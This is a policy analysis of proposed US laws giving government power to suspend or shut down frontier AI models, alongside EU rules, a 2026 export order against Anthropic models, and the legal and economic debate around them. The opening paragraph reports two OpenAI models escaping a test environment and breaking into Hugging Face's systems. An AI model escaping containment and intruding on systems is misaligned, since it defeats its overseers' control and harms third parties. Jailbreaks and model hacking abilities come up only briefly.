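Four proposals would give the government explicit power to stop a model. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act appeared the same week, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act followed in the autumn and early winter.

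The table draws on Trahan's summary of the July bill; Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026); and the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

| Proposal | Trigger | Power | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The commerce secretary may restrict or suspend development, internal use or release | Written reasons; orders expire after 45 or 90 days; a hearing; court review; reports to Congress |
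| MONITOR Act | A company wants to release an advanced model | No release without approval | Independent organisations assess the model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | A model fails government standards or seems unacceptably dangerous | The commerce secretary may block release; emergency halts; limits on the growth of capabilities | The sponsors promise due process |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A model could cause catastrophic harm | Homeland Security may order a company to throttle, limit, suspend or shut down the model | Responses graded by severity; consultation with the commerce secretary and the intelligence director |

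The July FRONTIER Act comes closest to what the rule-of-law critics want from an emergency power. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90. The secretary must justify an order at any hearing and can renew a final one only after making a new finding. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out another June letter on that ground, though an official could perhaps still send one by citing ordinary foreign policy concerns. Conner's proposal would close this gap because it calls for disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override whichever law the government uses.

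The same bill is weak on everyday standards. Officials would set minimum requirements for each large company's safety framework, but the company would choose its own risk thresholds. Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan's revised version still has no binding federal safety standards. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, asked the Senate for more. They wanted the government to set mandatory standards and require independent audits.

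The MONITOR Act would turn the administration's current practice into a real licensing system, and Congress would at least have to vote for it. The SAFE AI Act goes further by placing government evaluators inside the companies and making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. It is also the only one of the four proposals that deals directly with pacing. Officials could cap how fast capabilities grow or the resources that go into them, a common limit that companies in a race cannot impose on themselves.

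The SAFE draft's timing is awkward because most of its measures would start only after 18 months, while the secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately. For more than a year, the government could stop a model before it had written the standards for judging one. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the emergency power as limited to "a serious and immediate danger", so that phrase would be the main limit on the power at first.

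Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, but his office's announcement of the Kill Switch Act mentions neither an appeal nor an expiry date for orders. The bill would generally cover only companies earning at least $500 million a year from systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power. It would not cover a new laboratory with a powerful model and few customers, whereas the FRONTIER Act's emergency power has no minimum revenue.

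Ignoring a shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day under the Kill Switch Act, and up to $10 million a day under the July FRONTIER Act. A company with $20 billion in annual sales takes in about $55 million a day, so it might find paying the fine cheaper than complying. The FRONTIER Act also makes wilful violations a crime, which is harder to treat as a business expense.

The other main dispute has been over state law. The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own rules on catastrophic-risk reporting and audits. It was narrower than an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful overall because it overrode so many state laws. By December, none of the three newest texts (MONITOR, SAFE and the revised FRONTIER Act) overrode stronger state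 laws. Congress has passed none of the four proposals, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any still pending when a new Congress meets in January 2027.

### Europe's law for the most capable models

The European Union already has published rules. Under its AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model is an exception. It then has to test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and reduce any systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply to foreign companies that offer such models in Europe.

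The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later. The Commission can examine a model itself. If it finds a serious and substantiated concern, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine.

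A developer does not need the Commission's permission before release, but it has continuing duties, backed by a power to recall the model. In the hospital example, European officials would have clear authority to act against the model but no 72-hour deadline. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a wider consensus on requiring companies to write and publish safety frameworks. Such a requirement is much milder than approval before release and leaves a great deal to the company's judgment.

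### Immature tests, slow agencies and captured regulators

A licensing law depends on tests that can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and those tests are still poor. A model might pass because the testers missed something, and customers would then trust it more than they should. This is a good reason for officials to keep the power to reopen a decision after release, but a weaker reason to have no law, because the government already restricts models based on the same tests. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) observes that the June executive order rules out licensing but creates the benchmark that a mandatory system would need.

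Regulators can also enforce some duties without a good test of what a model can do. An auditor can check whether a company secured its model weights, kept its logs and reported its incidents. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that a government can constrain both development and release in ways that outsiders can verify. A law could begin with these duties and add pass marks for models as the tests improve.

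More funding would largely answer the complaint that reviews are slow. Rasser puts CAISI at roughly 30 staff, with about $30 million in total funding since 2024, around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. If five laboratories each released six models a year and every review took 30 days, CAISI would average two or three reviews at a time, with about 12 people on each and nobody left for emergencies. Rasser cites proposals for $84 million to $100 million a year, roughly the price of one F-35. He also expects the reviews to overlap with testing that companies already do, so they should delay launches by less than 30 days.

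Money alone would not ensure that the government could meet a 72-hour legal deadline for decisions. Congress would also have to keep the staff who can make them. The Brennan Center notes that the administration had cut a third of the staff of CISA, the cybersecurity agency that shares responsibility for the classified tests.

The most difficult objection is capture, in which a regulated industry comes to steer its regulator. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. If he is right, Anthropic was working against a strong power to block releases four months after its chief executive had asked for a power to block them.

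The July FRONTIER Act has some protection against this. Its private verifiers would have to disclose their funding and prove their independence from the AI industry. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But the largest developers would still choose their own verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly chose the agencies that rated their securities, and they shopped around for good ratings.

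The bill does less to protect the regulator from politicians. The commerce secretary would appoint the official who writes the rules and licenses the verifiers, and would also sign the emergency orders. Lutnick, who signed the June letter, is the current secretary. Rasser would give the agency's leaders fixed and staggered terms, ban them from moving straight into industry, and fund the agency through Congress so that it would not depend on company fees.

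Rasser is too confident when he argues that a new agency would carry strictly less risk of capture than a system in which the outcome depends on which chief executive can phone which cabinet secretary. The Just Security essay warns that making the current arrangement mandatory would entrench the leading companies, which can afford the reviews and help write the rules. A captured agency could also last for decades, while an informal practice may end with the administration that started it. Rasser's proposal partly addresses this, because the agency would close unless Congress periodically voted to renew it.

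## The case against restricting developers

Some critics would oppose a licensing agency however well Congress designed it, because they want companies to decide what to build and release, answerable to their customers and the courts. Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, made this case in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* in May 2026, before Trump signed the executive order. He pointed out that Anthropic had found the dangers of Mythos in its own tests and held the model back without a government order. He argued that companies know their models best and have reputations to protect, and that lawsuits will gradually show which practices cause harm.

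The June order gave these critics new arguments, but some of those arguments apply only to cutting off foreigners, not to a domestic licensing law.

### Defenders lose their tools

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter over the weekend after the order, asking the government to lift it. It had more than 40 signatures by Sunday evening and nearly 150 by Tuesday. Joe Levy, the chief executive of the security company Sophos, and the computer scientist Paul Vixie were among the first to sign. The signatories complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the signatories considered Anthropic's Mythos models "quite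 good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

The argument was mostly about proofs of concept, short programs that show an attacker could exploit a flaw. A security team with 500 reported flaws uses these programs to find out which flaws matter and whether a repair worked, but a criminal can use the same program to start a break-in. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and signed the letter, had seen a copy of Amazon's findings and said the prompts were designed for defensive work. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports her warning that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic's new classifier partly confirmed her warning, since it blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

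Defenders had a lot to lose from restrictions. Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, said in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that Mythos Preview helped Mozilla's Firefox team fix 271 bugs in a single release. Stamos also feared that American companies would remove security skills from future models to avoid the same punishment.

The letter is more convincing about Fable 5 than about Mythos 5. Stamos himself told Axios that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack. That makes it more reasonable to worry that a better jailbreak could reach the model underneath Fable.

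Flaws also have to be patched after they are found. Krikorian notes that by late May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of them, about 6%. A model that is better at finding flaws does little for a volunteer who already has a backlog, while an attacker with the same model could find the flaws that are still unpatched. This is a reason to give defenders the model first, as Anthropic did in April. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). If they were right, defenders have more to gain than usual from a head start and more to lose from an interruption to their work.

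But someone has to choose which defenders get access first. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that Cisco and the security company Dragos kept their preview access in June, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was cut off. A list of trusted partners will probably always favour large and well-connected organisations over a small hospital's IT staff.

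This objection applies to any order that takes a useful model away from defenders, whether officials issue it under export law or a domestic statute. It is a weak objection to reporting duties, or to a short review during which defenders already have access.

### Customers abroad stop trusting American suppliers

Anthropic reportedly has more than 300,000 business customers, and its revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa grew more than ninefold in a year. *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) reports that European companies were unsettled to learn that a foreign government could cut off something they used every day, with no warning and no appeal. Marc Warner, chief technology officer of the consultancy Accenture, told Birchall that "almost nobody" had taken this possibility seriously.

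Politicians reacted the same way. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Four days after the order, French prime minister Sébastien Lecornu cited the cutoff in connection with replacing the American company Palantir at France's domestic intelligence agency, according to Kurrant's *After The Fable 5 Cutoff, DGSI Drops Palantir For France's ChapsVision*.

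Mark Jamison, also of AEI, thinks restrictions of this kind are self-defeating. Blocked customers still want AI, so they buy it from someone else, and the new supplier tends to keep them. The American developer also loses the feedback that would have improved its model. Jamison would still restrict access for hostile governments and for clear military uses (Jamison 2026, *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*).

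Competitors used the order to market their own models. The day after it was issued, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised access without borders. Japan's Sakana promoted a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The order can have affected only the timing and advertising of these launches, because a frontier model takes longer than a day to train, but *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) treats the launches themselves as responses to Washington.

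Much of the wider shift away from American technology also began before June. The European Commission published its plans for technological independence nine days before the order. The plans include a law meant to ensure that no supplier has a "kill switch" over sensitive public systems, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. France's intelligence agency probably also began choosing its new supplier before the order, since the choice is unlikely to have taken only four days.

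Most customers had no better alternative. Mistral, the leading European developer, trails the American laboratories, and the Commission's plan to triple Europe's data centre capacity would take five to seven years. In a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, 43% of respondents said that cost and performance outweighed concerns about sovereignty. Warner told Birchall that most executives he speaks to still put cost and performance first. American companies will probably lose contracts because of the loss of trust, but over several years instead of all at once. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that Washington may gain leverage in the short term while encouraging allies to depend on it less.

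This argument counts mainly against export controls, because they single out foreigners. A law requiring every new model to be tested before release treats a bank in Frankfurt the same as one in Chicago, and it doesn't take away a model that either bank already relies on. A power to recall models after release brings back some of the risk of losing one. European companies already face that risk from their own regulators, but EU law at least gives the developer a right to be heard.

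### Laboratories lose their foreign engineers

More than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad, according to a MacroPolo count that Graylin and Rosenwasser cite. They say up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. They conclude that a ban on foreign nationals denies most of these laboratories' engineers access to their own best models.

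Counts of staff who were born or trained abroad overstate how many people the ban would shut out. Many of them have since become US citizens or obtained green cards, and ordinary export rules do not treat them as foreign persons. If 700 of a laboratory's 1,000 engineers were born abroad and half of those now have citizenship or a green card, the ban would shut out 350 people, still enough to disrupt nearly every team.

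In the longer term, restrictions would hurt hiring. A researcher with offers from San Francisco and London now has to consider that a letter from the Commerce Department could end her access to her own work. The June order didn't last long enough to show how many people would choose London.

The government could avoid most of this harm by exempting employees from the start, as it did for Mythos 5 after two weeks. It would still have to guard against spies, but vetting each person does that better than a rule based on citizenship, which would miss an American working for a foreign government. The objection therefore applies mostly to badly drafted export controls, and not to domestic licensing laws, which have no need to consider an engineer's nationality.

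### Licensing protects the largest companies

Lyons's main economic objection is that a company has to pay for compliance before it can sell anything. Anthropic and OpenAI can easily absorb the cost, but a start-up may not be able to. He notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023. Lyons accepts that Altman's fears about AI were sincere, but quotes the economist Harold Demsetz, who said that utilities often sought regulation because of "the inconvenience of competition". Licensing could also make products more alike, since every company would have to pass the same test.

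How much a mandatory review deters newcomers depends on which companies the law covers. Suppose a review costs $5 million. That would be negligible for a company with $20 billion in annual sales, but a quarter of the revenue of a start-up with $20 million. Few companies that small train frontier models, however. If the law covers only models that cost at least $100 million to train, the review adds at most 5% to that cost, and the price of computing power keeps out far more newcomers than the review does.

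The objection gets stronger as training gets cheaper. If developers could produce an equally capable model for $10 million, the same review would add 50% to the cost. Lawmakers would then have to choose between exempting cheap models, some of which might be dangerous, and burdening the companies most likely to challenge the leaders. Public funding for the reviews would ease this problem. People who fear a race might accept less competition, since in Gan's model catastrophe is more likely when there are more competitors.

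Lyons also doubts that a government could certify a model as safe, because a model, unlike a drug, can respond to endless requests in ways that even its developer cannot predict. But the same uncertainty affects the in-house tests his alternative depends on.

Any rule with a large fixed cost can protect incumbents. This objection mostly doesn't apply to export controls, which in June restricted one of the largest AI companies but not its smaller competitors.

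### The state gains control over information and trade

A government that can stop a widely used model has power over all its users. Krikorian calls the ability to switch off a deployed system "a new instrument of state power". He notes that the administration's own national security memo says no company should be able to "disable or degrade" an AI system that soldiers depend on without the government's approval. In June the government did something similar to a system that civilians used, within one evening.

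Control over models affects information as well as trade, because people ask them about medicine, law and politics. An agency that decides whether a model may be sold could press the developer to change its answers, and the developer would have good reason to agree.

China shows how review before release can be combined with control over content. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that every AI service for the public there must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before launch, and that more than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025. They argue from this that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry, and the evidence supports them. But they set aside the controls on content that China's rules also include. Stamos told Axios that the June order was "closer to China than what I recognize as the United States".

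Companies would still hold this power if the decision were left to them. Anthropic can withdraw a model or change how it answers, and its customers have little say. They can switch to a competitor, but switching would not help an American company avoid a federal order that covers every developer. A good law would let officials act only on listed dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and would forbid them to consider the opinions in a model's answers. Courts could then strike down an order that went further.

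This argument counts against any measure that lets officials block a model, especially if they can do so in secret. It applies much less to reporting requirements, because a company that files a report can still sell its product.

### How far markets reward safety

Lyons's alternative depends on companies having commercial reasons to be careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines in theory how strong those reasons are when one provider rents out an AI model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gave a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency would suffer the reputational damage or pay the fine, and the provider would bear neither directly.

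The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each agency, and each agency adds training of its own before they compete for customers. An agency's cost per sale is

c = a + b/N^β, with N = k + n^ρ.

Here, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b measures how costly poor safety is. N is the effective amount of safety data, combining the agency's own data k and the provider's data n. The exponent ρ is below 1 because general data suits the agency's task less well, and β measures how quickly extra data reduces accidents.

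Competition gives each agency an extra reason to invest, because lower costs let it take customers from its rivals. The agencies as a group gain nothing when customers move between them, so together they would prefer to spend less. The difference depends on the number of agencies, m, and the similarity of their products, γ, which runs from 0 to 1. Lower costs are worth (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times as much to one agency as to the whole industry. With five agencies and γ at 0.5, the ratio is 2.33. In that case, if β is 1 and the provider does little training itself, each agency uses about 53% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profits.

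Adding competitors can also reduce investment in safety, because each agency makes fewer sales and so has less to gain from avoiding accidents. By the same formulas, going from two agencies to five reduces each one's safety data by about 17%. Competition raises investment when the products are already very similar (γ above two-thirds for two agencies), or when there are so many agencies that the provider finds it worth doing all the safety training itself.

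The provider is more likely to invest too little in training, because its training benefits every agency but it collects only part of that benefit through its fees. Suppose it charges flat subscriptions, captures half of the gains and has a ρ of 0.5. As long as the agencies still do some training themselves, the provider invests only a quarter of what would be best for the industry. The agencies make up the difference, so the chatbots end up equally safe, but each agency pays separately for work that the provider could have done once. If the agencies do no training, the chatbots can end up less safe.

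Tsoy finds that a compulsory minimum never reduces total safety if regulators enforce it perfectly. A moderate minimum for the provider can raise the industry's profits, because it secures training that the agencies would have been willing to pay for together, but a very strict one may drive the provider out of the market. The model was built to show how profit encourages safety, but it also gives a reason for modest regulation.

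The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks. The travel agency cares about bad advice because its own customers complain. If a criminal used the same underlying AI model to attack a hospital, the hospital would not be the agency's customer and might never have dealt with the provider. Lyons would rely on lawsuits here, but a court can award damages only after the attack, and only if the victim can trace it to a developer able to pay. The market argument is therefore reasonable against proposals to license ordinary chatbots but weak against limits on AI models that could cause mass harm.

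### A voluntary scheme that pays for itself

Companies might also organise their own restraint. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) proposes a neutral matchmaker that would help competing laboratories share computing power, data and some research. It would charge a fee on each deal to fund alignment research. The fee is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm an activity does to others. Here the harm is that cooperation speeds up both laboratories and leaves less time to make their systems safe.

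The scheme is meant to eliminate what Kapelko, following earlier work, calls the Suicide Region, the range of prizes for which companies race to launch even though each expects to lose money once it counts the risk of disaster. Suppose a launch costs $10 billion, the second company gets 20% of the prize, a disaster would cost each company $100 billion, and the chance of a safe launch is 80%. Being first is better than being second once the prize exceeds about $21 billion, but it is profitable only above about $47 billion. Between those figures, companies launch because they fear coming second. If alignment research raised the chance of a safe launch to about 97%, this range would disappear.

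Two companies worth $100 billion each might gain $4 billion in total from a deal. If a matchmaker charges $1.3 billion, each company keeps $1.35 billion. To arrange the deal themselves, they would have to work out what to share, agree on intellectual property and check that the other side complied. If that cost $3 billion in total, each would keep only $0.5 billion, so they would use the matchmaker. In general, companies join if the fee is less than both the gain from the deal and the cost of arranging it alone.

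Once they have met through the matchmaker, they could avoid the next fee by dealing directly, but the matchmaker would exclude them if it found out. If they make one deal per period and detection is certain, they keep using the matchmaker as long as they value a deal in the next period at more than about a third of a deal today.

Kapelko's formula gives a fee of $1.3 billion if a disaster costs $100 billion, five years of safety research give an 80% chance of a safe launch, and the companies' values grow by 20% a year. If the disaster would instead cost the public $10 trillion, the correct fee is about $129 billion, and no company would pay that for its share of a $4 billion gain. In this example, the companies use the matchmaker only if the disaster would cost less than about $233 billion, because above that the fee exceeds the $3 billion it would cost them to arrange the deal themselves.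 The matchmaker could charge less, but by Kapelko's reasoning it would then subsidise the danger it was set up to reduce. A voluntary scheme can make companies pay for losses about as large as their own gains, but not for most of the harm that would justify coercion.

Funding safety research could also do damage, because research into how models work often helps developers make them more capable. Kapelko proves that if too much of the funded work has this effect, safety research never catches up, however many deals the matchmaker arranges. The matchmaker would therefore have to measure each project's effect on capabilities and refuse any above a set limit, although researchers still dispute how to classify some of this work.

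The scheme also works best if it starts well before the companies are close to launching, but their chiefs say they are already racing. They might need the government's permission first because of competition law.

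## Whether export law and the Constitution allow it

When voluntary schemes fall short, a government needs legal power to compel a company. In June 2026, the Commerce Department claimed that export law already gave it that power over two AI models. The claim depends on several new interpretations of the law, and no court has ruled on it.

### The two grounds in the letter

Before the order's text was public, outsiders had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security pointed to the Commerce Department's power over exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. In the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, Lutnick instead cited one section of ECRA and one section of the EAR.

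Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It can do this through an is-informed letter, but officials first have to identify the technology. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process for identifying it. Kessler later said the is-informed letter had needed no interagency review. He may be right about such letters in general, but that doesn't explain how Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came to count as an identified emerging technology.

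Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that specific exports need a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will go to military-intelligence users or purposes in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. A typical case might involve a distributor in Dubai that buys American signal-processing software and supplies the Chinese army's intelligence service.

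Lutnick wrote that officials feared Anthropic's models could be diverted to foreign military intelligence, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, but News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The regulation requires such a risk, and he asserted one without giving facts to support it.

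Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities provide a factual basis for export controls. That seems fair for Mythos 5, but for Fable 5 it depends on whether a foreign intelligence service could get past the safeguards.

### Whether a model counts as technology

Lutnick applied the licence requirement to the models themselves. Mayer Brown says this would be the first time the Commerce Department had treated an AI model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. ECRA defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of another item. Plans for a missile engine qualify because a factory needs them to build the engine. Lutnick did not name any item that requires Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to develop, produce or use.

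The government's best argument is about the weights, which are information that anyone needs to run the model. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself". The AI Diffusion Rule, which listed weights, was still legally in effect at the time. A court would probably accept that BIS can control the export of weights.

But Anthropic wasn't exporting weights. If "model" means what a customer uses, the government has to show that the customer needs it to make something else, such as a controlled hacking tool, and not merely that it makes the job easier. Anthropic's tests are evidence against such a need for Fable 5, because weaker models found the same flaws.

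Officials could call the model software instead. They could still use Section 744.22(b) to stop Anthropic from sending the weights abroad, because it covers any item subject to the EAR. But they would have trouble restricting access by foreigners inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule covers only technology and source code, not object code (the form of a program that a computer runs). Weights look much more like object code than like source code, which people write. On this reading, a Canadian engineer in San Francisco could keep using the model.

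Rozenshtein has suggested a neater theory, that each of the model's answers might count as technology. If a user in Shanghai asked how to build a controlled missile part and the model gave working instructions, the answer would be the export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter did not mention individual answers or the controlled items they might help to build. The theory could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it is a poor reason to block a whole model when most of its answers have nothing to do with weapons.

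### Whether hosted access is an export

The main obstacle for the government is BIS's long-held view that remote use of software is not an export if the user never receives the technology or source code. BIS set this out in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown notes that companies widely relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website at the end of June 2026.

BIS added in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. A release occurs only if the item reveals the technology. A Fable user types a request and gets back text, which reveals nothing about the weights or the code.

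The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way. In 2009 a company could host a program on its server and reveal little about how it worked. If customers can now copy much of what a model can do by questioning it, hosting protects the technology less than it did when BIS wrote its opinions.

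The comparison with object code weakens this reply. BIS leaves object code out of the deemed-export rule even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it, slowly and imperfectly. Distillation also takes a great many questions, so a limit on how many each customer may ask would address it while still letting a hospital in Lyon use the model.

The government could also argue from the law's purpose, since a Chinese intelligence officer who can get Mythos 5 to break into a network doesn't need the weights. This is a strong argument for a rule on remote access, but it does not show that Congress has already made one.

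When Lutnick sent the letter, Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. That inference is weak on its own, since legislators sometimes write a bill to confirm a power an agency already has, but it is more persuasive alongside three advisory opinions that reach the same conclusion. When BIS tightened the rules on renting chips in November, it did so by requiring a licence to supply chips to the data centre, so it did not have to call the rental an export.

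Judges are also less likely than they once were to accept an agency's view of its own powers. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that judges still give an agency's view some weight, depending on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it has been. BIS changed its position in a letter that gave no reasons, so it would have to explain the change.

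The government would probably lose a case over ordinary customers. Its case is much stronger for Anthropic's foreign engineers who handle the weights directly, because the Harvard Law Review essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release. But those engineers were among the first people Lutnick exempted for Mythos 5.

### Whether the order could cover every foreigner

Section 744.22 is about particular countries, but Lutnick's order covered every foreign person. The government can reply that spies hide their identities, for example by using a front company in Singapore or a German engineer's stolen password. On this argument, a rule against diversion would be nearly useless if it applied only to customers who gave a Russian address.

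The risk that a foreign customer might pass an item on to the named countries justifies some controls on customers elsewhere, but not the same controls on everyone. BIS could have required a licence for customers in the named countries, and identity checks or limits on use for everyone else. If the mere possibility of passing an item on were enough to justify a worldwide licence requirement, the list of countries would have no effect, because almost any item could be passed on. Mayer Brown calls the use of these grounds for a worldwide requirement "without precedent".

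The emerging-technology section of ECRA suits a worldwide order better than the military-intelligence rule does, because it isn't tied to military intelligence in a few countries. But the section requires an identification process that the government hasn't carried out. The military-intelligence rule lets officials act quickly against one company but doesn't easily cover the whole world. One of the two has to support the entire order on its own, so the government can't combine the section's breadth with the rule's speed.

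The president has a separate power to restrict foreign transactions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most US sanctions. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so hosted access to a model fits more easily under IEEPA than under the EAR. But IEEPA's Berman Amendment, which has no exact counterpart in the EAR, stops the president from using the law to restrict "informational materials", and a model's answers might qualify. The Treasury office that runs sanctions also has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

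### Legion's lawsuit

A customer challenged the order in court before Anthropic's dispute with the Commerce Department was over. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, asking a judge to cancel the order and signalling that it would seek an injunction against enforcement.

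According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under both ECRA and IEEPA, and that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. Congress has exempted most decisions under ECRA from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the law normally used to challenge federal agencies, so a company in Legion's position has to show that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, not just that they reasoned badly.

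A week later Lutnick withdrew the order, and Legion dropped the case before the judge decided whether the order was lawful. Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, confirmed the dismissal on 31 July in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

Courts sometimes continue with a case after the government withdraws the action being challenged, if the government could easily repeat it. Legion had a decent argument for continuing. In his withdrawal letter, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick reserves the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

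He also kept the legal theory. In his public announcement, printed in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he said a licence is "no longer required" for exports and deemed exports of the models. That wording implies that the government had been entitled to require one.

### The encryption cases

The United States last used export law against software that ordinary people wanted to share when it restricted encryption software, and those people relied on the First Amendment.

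In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project. The government treated strong encryption as a weapon, so he needed an export licence to publish the program or discuss it at conferences. He sued, and a federal judge in California ruled in 1996 that his code was speech. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reached the same result in 1999, reasoning that programmers read source code to understand one another's ideas. It did not extend the protection to object code.

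The Ninth Circuit later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules, so *Bernstein* doesn't bind any court. Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to put encryption programs on his website, got a more lasting ruling from the Sixth Circuit in 2000. *Junger v. Daley* held that the First Amendment protects source code as a way of exchanging ideas about programming. The court added that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. By then the Commerce Department ran the encryption controls under the EAR, the same regulations Lutnick used in 2026.

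Later courts have mostly focused on the second half of *Junger*, which concerns the government's power to regulate what code does. They have upheld restrictions on programs that break copy protection and on files for printing guns. An engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulates a nuclear reactor argued that code is speech, but in 2008 a judge refused to dismiss the charges. Mark and Scher point out that the judges in these cases disagreed about whether software is speech but agreed that the government could regulate what it does.

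### Whether weights are speech

Mark and Scher compare model weights to object code because weights are instructions to a machine, and even specialists cannot find an idea in billions of numbers by reading them. Rozenshtein (2024) takes the same view in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a limit on sharing weights regulates what the weights do, and that courts have repeatedly allowed such limits even for source code, which is far more expressive.

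On the other side, another essay in Lawfare argues that a language model is a model of human expression, and so has a claim to be "pure speech". On that view, the government would have to meet strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and a rule that restricts no more speech than necessary. The comparison with object code is also inexact, because a language model produces essays and arguments, whereas a compiled spreadsheet program adds up columns.

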